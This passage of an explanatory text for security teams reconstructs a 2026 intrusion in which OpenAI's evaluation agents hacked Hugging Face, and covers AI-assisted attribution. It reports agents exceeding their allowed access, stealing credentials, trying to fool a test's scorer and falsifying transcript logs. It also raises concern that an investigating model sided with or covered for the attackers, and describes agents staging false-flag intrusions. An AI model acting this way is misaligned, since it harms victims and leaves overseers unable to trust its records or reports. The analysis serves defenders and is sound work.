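Hugging Face used ordinary software to support some of its most important claims. To check whether the agents had altered the programs it distributes, the company compared each published package with its expected digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. All the packages matched. Network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy of one internal database. A review of the source code found no unauthorised changes, although the agents had gained the access needed to make them.

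Hugging Face also took steps that would protect it even if the timeline were wrong. ZenML reports that Hugging Face replaced credentials even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed, and rebuilt the core clusters they had compromised. In a post for SANS, Rob T. Lee writes that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident that the company's responders reviewed.

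Lee explains that the agents had left pieces of benchmark code around the systems, and responders couldn't tell these from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. To clean a machine selectively, the team would have had to judge every piece correctly, whereas reinstalling it from a trusted copy removed them all. Reinstalling couldn't undo the data theft, though, so the company still had to reconstruct the incident to find out what the agents had read.

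### Why the hosted models refused

Before using GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's team tried hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Both noze and ZenML identify the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team had to send them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

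An investigator who wants to know what an encrypted program does can send exactly the same request as a criminal who wants to reuse it, which makes it hard for the safeguards to block one without blocking the other. The answer helps both, since an explanation of how an exploit works is most of what somebody needs to repeat it.

The team moved the work to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where no provider could block a request. This also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the use of a Chinese model against the attack got more attention than the intrusion itself. Hugging Face hasn't said how accurately the hosted models would have done the same work, so the case shows that GLM-5.2 was usable, but not whether it was as accurate as they would have been.

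Other defenders have had the same trouble, including Cisco Talos with Fable and the SIABench researchers with GPT-5. The Talos case is more worrying for a SOC because the group's account already had relaxed restrictions, which suggests that a provider's approval doesn't guarantee an answer.

The case against such safeguards is that they delay defenders while attackers find ways around them. A commentary in SC Media argues that a defensive model that refuses to process malware or stolen credentials is of little use during an incident. Attackers have also succeeded in using hosted models. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes logs that the research group OpenAnalysis recovered from a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents to compromise at least 14 companies.

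The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. It has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the incident is as much evidence for safeguards as against them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The effect of a model's refusal depends on what other models are available. As downloadable models improve, a refusal hinders prepared defenders less, but it also stops fewer attackers. It hurts unprepared defenders most, because it comes in the middle of an incident. Hugging Face runs models as part of its business and could switch within days, but a hospital or retailer probably couldn't.

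Lee therefore advises security teams to test a downloadable model in advance, as does Hugging Face. Lee argues that teams should not count an exception process as a fallback. The test should include real malware and attack commands from an old case, because a model that summarises routine logs may refuse to process this material. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns teams not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

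### The second reconstruction

The other team studied the attack from the agents' side. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

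They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do the reading and spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents, which often directed many sub-agents, searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

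Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about what this did to their confidence. They checked passages by hand where they could, but a short excerpt rarely made sense without a lot of context, and they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent". They give three reasons for concern:

- The agents made errors and poor judgements that the investigators didn't catch for some time, so there are probably others that nobody has caught.
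- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Its summaries may have made the attackers' reasoning look too innocent, or their coordination too impressive.
- GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have.

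No benchmark in the earlier sections tests for the last two problems. A summary can quote every record correctly and still favour the attacker's version of events. Using a model from a different developer might reduce the risk of collusion, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent bias towards whatever the model reads. Hugging Face got this possible advantage by accident when it used GLM-5.2, because it didn't yet know which model had attacked it.

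The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also say that without AI the investigation would have been infeasible in the time they had. A security team with a large incident will often have to choose between accepting such errors and not finishing the investigation in time.

### Mistakes the investigators caught

Wijk and colleagues did not correct one misreading until the final visit. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was the name of an agent, usually the one that coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. They don't say whether the mistake began with a person or a model. A citation check would not have caught it, because the word did appear in the messages.

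They also sensibly merged attempts to trick the test's scorer and attempts to tamper with logs into one category, because the software that sorted messages by topic was known to be especially bad at telling them apart.

To estimate how much activity their data covered, they randomly chose 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but gaps within the transcripts reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90%. A security team could check a reconstruction the same way, by picking random events from the raw logs and seeing whether the timeline accounts for them.

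The selection of evidence also mattered. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for use of the message board. The investigators significantly revised their report after each return visit. OpenAI supplied all the data and could redact the published version. The team states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

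### Where the two accounts agree

The main sequence of events is the same in both accounts. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's server reveal data it shouldn't have. That afternoon another agent ran commands on the servers, and the agents then spread through the internal network. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and those of the third-party machine, while Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts and messages held by OpenAI. This agreement is better evidence than any number of repeat runs by one model on one set of logs. The accounts aren't fully independent, because Hugging Face had published its timeline before Wijk and colleagues finished.

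The accounts differ on whether the attacker was one agent or many. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", and its first disclosure described an autonomous system working through a swarm of short-lived machines. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 700 participating agents. Hugging Face may have had trouble telling the agents apart in its logs because they shared the same outside base and stolen credentials.

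The two accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that many already believed their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's explanation was reasonable and partly right, but a log of commands shows only what an attacker opened, so the reason has to be guessed. A weakness of the later explanation is that it relies on models that tended to side with the agents.

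An early version of Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in the discussion post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described the five customer datasets that the agents accessed as holding challenge solutions. The version that Schneier quoted on 3 August refers more cautiously to datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges. The first wording stated an inference as fact, much as a model does when it reports the contents of a file from its name.

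### Evidence that turned up later

Attackers who stage their tools on public websites leave copies that outsiders can find. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, lists 547 objects from two public repositories that the agents used as a drop-off point. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported a larger find in September. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service. Each link held one piece and the address of the next. The researchers followed these chains and put together more than 80,000 programs and messages.

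Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list. It told the researchers that the list's contents duplicated material it already had. If so, its reconstruction had covered the content well despite missing a major source. But the claim of duplication is Hugging Face's own, and the researchers found several kinds of behaviour that nobody had made public, such as searches of the company's internal Slack messages.

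The links stayed online for more than two months, and some contained credentials. Hugging Face had cancelled those credentials in July, so their exposure did no further harm. If it had replaced only the credentials that appeared in its timeline, it would have been safe only if the timeline was complete.

### When the logs themselves are false

Wijk and colleagues found that attacking agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were crude tests. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but they can't rule them out because a skilful one would look like an ordinary record.

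Most of the safeguards in earlier sections compare a model's statement with the log. They can't detect a false log entry, because the model quotes it accurately, the lookup program finds the quotation, and the analyst who opens the log sees the same words. Having several models read the same log doesn't help either.

A second record of an event can help confirm what happened if it comes from a system the attacker didn't control. Hugging Face applied this idea when it matched the agents' log with its own, since the agents' log alone might have contained commands that never ran or had no effect. But the agents also gained full control of some of Hugging Face's machines, and the logs on those machines were less trustworthy from then on. Network traffic records kept elsewhere were harder for the agents to change, so they were a good basis for ruling out a bulk copy of the database.

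In the invented theft from `files01`, the attacker logged in as `svc_backup`. If that account had administrator rights, the attacker could have deleted the 02:21 entry about packing the finance folder, or changed the 02:23 entry from 212 megabytes to 2. A router's own count of the outgoing traffic would reveal the changed number but not the deleted command, because a router doesn't record what programs run on a server.

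For each step in a timeline, an investigator should therefore note which machine wrote the evidence and whether the attacker controlled that machine at the time. Ordinary software can do most of this once the team knows when the attacker took over each machine. The team can then give a model this information with each log entry, but none of the tests in earlier sections measures whether models give less weight to entries written while the attacker controlled the machine.

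Lee warns that an AI attacker like this one fabricates evidence "at volume, without meaning to", and describes the Hugging Face records as full of the agents' monologues, along with the benchmark code that looked like rootkits. If an agent writes that it has gained control of a database when it hasn't, a model that reads the note may report a theft that never took place. Many of the "decoys" Hugging Face described may have been mistakes and abandoned attempts, though the word suggests intent.

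### What was new about the attacker

The weaknesses Hugging Face lists are ordinary: unsafe processing of datasets, broad access rights, long-lived credentials and an exposed cloud service that issues credentials. The most damaging step was probably the theft of a shared credential, which gave administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration error. The company says a capable person could have found and used the same flaws.

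The agents left a much longer log than a person would have. On 11 July they took an action every 11 seconds on average, around the clock. Most of their actions failed, and they often returned to earlier leads. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) highlights Hugging Face's point that such attackers can try more paths and leave more evidence for defenders to interpret.

Thousands of failed attempts give detectors more chances to catch an attack, but according to Lee the individual probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Software that adds up weak signals, like the second stage of Canale's simulated pipeline, is well suited to detecting this kind of attacker. But it may also produce so many alerts about failed attempts that analysts are slow to reach the one that succeeded.

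The agents' machines were also short-lived. ZenML reports that each had a new identity and a random name, and noze counts more than a hundred single-use addresses in the main command channel. An investigator who searches by address, as in the search for 203.0.113.44, would find only a small part of such an attack. The techniques and the encryption key were more stable than the addresses, which is part of why finding the key helped so much.

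Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. These decoys also make an investigation more reliable. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so an alert about one needs far less interpretation than an alert about an unusual login.

### Other intrusions by AI agents

Volume isn't always the problem. On 10 May 2026, Sysdig recorded an attack in which an AI agent apparently did everything after the initial break-in. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes how the agent moved in four steps from a vulnerable programming notebook on the web to an internal database, and copied the database within an hour. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* adds that the agent stole two cloud credentials on the way and used them from 11 IP addresses.

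An investigator could read the records of such a short attack by hand, but not in time to stop it. Investigations in Prophet Security's survey took 75 minutes on average, so the data would be gone before a typical one finished. For this kind of attack, a fast, roughly correct verdict may be more useful than a careful timeline.

The campaign with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, falls between these two cases. VPNCentral reports that a person gave the agents broad goals and the agents worked out the technical steps, with Claude doing most of the work. The recovered logs included material from the attacker's side, so investigators could see this division of labour directly. Hugging Face's logs from the third-party machine recorded what the agents did but not whose they were. When the company published its first account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

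## Naming the attacker

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's first account of the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the intrusion but had not identified the attacker. This is common, because logs record what happened on a machine and give only indirect evidence of who caused it.

### From log entries to a sponsor

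Attribution usually takes three steps, and each can go wrong. For the invented theft from `files01`, they might look like this:

| Step | Conclusion | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From log entries to techniques | An intruder used a stolen password at 02:19 | An administrator logged in from home |
| From techniques to a group | A known group steals files this way | Other groups do the same |
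| From the group to a sponsor | The government behind the group ordered the theft | Members of the group stole the files for profit |

If an investigator is 90% sure of the techniques, 50% sure of the group given those techniques, and 80% sure of the sponsor given that group, the probability that all three are correct is 36%.

The second step is difficult because groups share methods. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) uses the MITRE ATT&CK profiles of five groups: Russian intelligence's APT28, APT29 and APT44, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. All five are expected to begin by scanning for targets, checking which network services are running, and guessing passwords, so an intrusion that starts this way could be the work of any of them. Even a correct group name may leave the sponsor's role unclear. APT41, for example, both spies for the state and steals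 for money.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence $E$ helps to decide between groups $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

If both groups nearly always scan for targets, the last fraction is about 1 and the scan barely changes the odds. A rarer trait is more useful. If a phrase appears in half of $A$'s programs and 1% of $B$'s, finding it multiplies the odds in favour of $A$ by 50.

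A *false flag* exploits this reasoning. If $B$ learns about the phrase and plants it in a quarter of its own programs, finding it only doubles the odds. Published descriptions of a group's habits therefore help impostors as well as investigators.

### Labelling the techniques

Models are fairly good at finding ATT&CK techniques in written text. Balassone and colleagues cite one system that extracted them from threat reports with an F1 of 82%. They also cite a study of intrusion detection rules in which language models reasoned better about context but were less precise than conventional models trained for the task.

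*CyLens* (2025) describes a family of models with extra training in threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. The 8-billion-parameter version found 93.74% of the techniques, and the 70-billion-parameter version found 88.26%. These figures measure only recall, so they don't show how many wrong techniques the models also listed, and each wrong technique can point to the wrong group.

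Labelling logs is harder than labelling a report, because the model has to determine whether an attempted technique worked. In SecLog-Bench, models often gave a definite answer about how far an attack had got when the records were too incomplete to show this.

### Naming the group

CTIBench, a set of tests from the Rochester Institute of Technology based mostly on data from 2024, includes an early version of the attribution task, in which the model has to name the group or malware family responsible for an incident. According to *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026), two Llama models were more than 36% accurate on each of three CTIBench tasks, including this one, and GPT-4 was the best model overall. SentinelLABS compares the tests to a certification exam because each question has one fixed answer and the model can't look for more evidence or revise its view.

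The 2025 results in *CyLens* show a large gap between general and specialised models. GPT-4o named the right threat actor 40.31% of the time, while the two smaller CyLens models did so 79.52% and 83.74% of the time. The paper also criticises OpenAI's o1 for blaming an "outside attacker" in a case involving the software flaw Log4Shell, where the reference answer was Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. Many different attackers exploited Log4Shell, so if the flaw was the main clue, o1 could not have been more specific without outside knowledge or a guess.

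Scores also depend on how lenient the scoring is. *AURA* (2025), which presents a multi-agent attribution system, assesses both the group and the country. A model that confuses APT28 with APT29 still gets the country right, since both are Russian. The paper also measures whether the correct group is among the two most likely, and whether it appears in any of three attempts. A model that is right 40% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time, but an investigator wouldn't know which attempt to believe.

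Newer tests come closer to an analyst's work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) uses material from working threat intelligence teams and reference answers written by experts, and it requires models to explain who was behind an incident and what caused it. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) separates technique extraction, group identification and false-flag detection, which can show where an attribution fails.

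### Remembered answers and finished reports

A model may recognise a published case instead of working out who was responsible. SentinelLABS considers it almost certain that CTIBench and the other tests it reviewed overlap with models' training data. Hiding the group's name doesn't prevent recognition if the victim, the date or an unusual file name identifies the case. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) explains that AthenaBench, a successor to CTIBench, reduces the problem by drawing new material from live sources.

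The Hugging Face intrusion would now make a poor test because a model exposed to news coverage could name OpenAI without weighing any evidence. On 16 July, the best answer was that nobody knew who the attacker was, but a test that accepts only OpenAI as the answer would mark that wrong.

Analysts who write incident reports have also already done much of the investigation. They have removed harmless activity and decided which events belong together, and they may have chosen details because they already had a suspect. Raw logs contain none of this interpretation. The reference answer is usually an analyst's conclusion too, so if a false flag fooled the analyst, a model gets credit for repeating the mistake. Accuracy on reports is therefore likely to overstate how well a model would name an attacker from logs.

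### Consistency and confidence

Even extracting a group's name from a report can be difficult. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to extract the group, the campaign's start date, the vulnerabilities and the method of attack. Their precision was 0.76, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 in earlier studies that used sentences or paragraphs. Length is a plausible cause of the gap, but the studies also differ in other ways. A full report often mentions other groups that used the same method, and a model can mistake one of them for the attacker.

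In a second task, the models received only a group's name and had to supply facts such as its country and goals. Mezzi and colleagues found that the models were overconfident and gave varying answers to the same question. Examples or extra training only partly helped. These models are now old, but the same measurements would be just as useful for new ones.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

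$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Suppose a model names a group in ten cases with 90% confidence each time and gets six right. The *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.30. The *Brier score*, which averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.33. If the model had given the same answers with 60% confidence, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.24.

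The difference matters when software accepts attributions automatically. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the software would enter four wrong names from the overconfident model into the case files, but it would refer all ten of the calibrated model's cases to a person.

### How OpenAI turned out to be responsible

Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure of 16 July. It said that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research, but that it did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted downloadable one. In fact, a developer was testing its own models with reduced safeguards, so an attribution test that offered only those two options would have had no correct answer.

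Elastic labelled the intrusion with ATT&CK techniques such as exploiting a public-facing application, using valid accounts and finding unsecured credentials. These labels describe what happened reasonably well, but they would fit too many attackers to identify this one.

OpenAI didn't suspect itself at first either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI describes in its technical report how it then found the connection:

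1. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal package server. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face.
2. They found that an earlier run had used an account at an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1, to hold files for its attacks.
3. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them.
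4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. It had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the reply about the credentials as the moment when OpenAI realised what had happened. The technical report is more cautious and treats that match as a sign that the two incidents might be the same, which the other two matches then supported. This caution makes sense, because each match had another possible explanation:

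| Found by both companies | Why it was not enough alone |
|---|---|
| Two stolen Hugging Face credentials | The agents had left credentials in public places, where others could have copied them |
| The same storage account | A password for the account had already leaked online |
| The name of OpenAI's package server | An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have left it |

Together they made a strong case, and OpenAI's records of its test runs linked the attack to the operator. Hugging Face had no access to those records, but its investigation supplied details that OpenAI could match against them. OpenAI's account of these steps doesn't mention a language model. The discovery was also partly luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

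On 21 July OpenAI (2026) stated that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had driven the intrusion. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat this statement as marketing until someone corroborated it, since it also advertised the models' capabilities. That advice was reasonable at the time, but the matching evidence and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined have since corroborated the statement well.

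The names in the evidence could also have pointed to the wrong party. The agents searched for material about the ExploitGym test, but Hugging Face wrote, in the version of its timeline that Schneier quotes, that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the evaluation. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its attribution of a third party.

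Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Identifying the model would not have shown that anybody ordered the attack. OpenAI ran the agents but says it did not intend their actions.

### Do AI agents leave a signature?

If many attackers use the same agents, their intrusions may start to look alike. Balassone and colleagues tested this by telling agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate each of the five groups in 20 runs against AI defenders. The agents broke into 2 to 12 machines in every run on a simulated company network, but almost none on a better-segmented military network.

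The paper reports that all 20 runs began with the same three techniques, although its list for one run leaves out scanning. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, the agents also took over the defenders' Velociraptor software and used it to send commands. None of the group profiles included instructions to do this.

Some differences appeared later in the attacks. The paper links APT28 to logging in with a stolen password hash, and APT29 to tricking a domain controller into sending password data. But its results also list the first method in runs imitating Lazarus, APT41 and APT44, and the second in a run imitating APT44. Agents got far enough to differ on only one network, and each group had only two runs there, so chance could explain much of the variation.

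Balassone and colleagues also conclude that false flags have become easy. On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques in the runs appeared in the ATT&CK profile of the group being imitated. However, these scores compare each run only with its intended group, and the profiles overlap, so the same run might match another group equally well. In a real case, an analyst would also look for custom malware, encrypted command channels and efforts to hide traces. The agents used no such malware or channels and did little to hide their traces. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can obscure its operator than that it can frame somebody else.

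It also used one attacking model and, in the main runs, one set of agent software. Other combinations may leave different traces. A preliminary test with different software reproduced distinctive behaviour for two of the five groups.

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examines the files left by the Hugging Face attackers. It describes sound encryption and a crude eight-line password stealer from the same day, and concludes that the quality of a tool revealed nothing about who had made it. But it also describes a homemade encryption method that recurred in four generations of tools. A trait like that can connect separate parts of one campaign even when it doesn't identify the operator.

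Other traits can show that the attacker was probably an AI. Elastic's examples are repeating actions that had already succeeded, following a skilled exploit with a malformed command, and leaving encryption keys behind. References to a benchmark can also reveal the agent's task, which narrows the list of likely operators. But these references are easy to fake, since anyone can put "ExploitGym" in a command.

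The skill and scale of an attack are becoming less useful clues to who carried it out. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* contrasts a China-linked group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets with a single operator who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. An investigator who assumed the second campaign required a large team would have looked for the wrong kind of attacker.

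The best evidence may therefore be outside the victim's logs. Anthropic disclosed the first of those campaigns, and the company that disclosed the second had recovered material from the attacker. A model provider can connect activity on its service to an account, though the account may be stolen or registered under a false name. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own computers leaves no such record with a provider.
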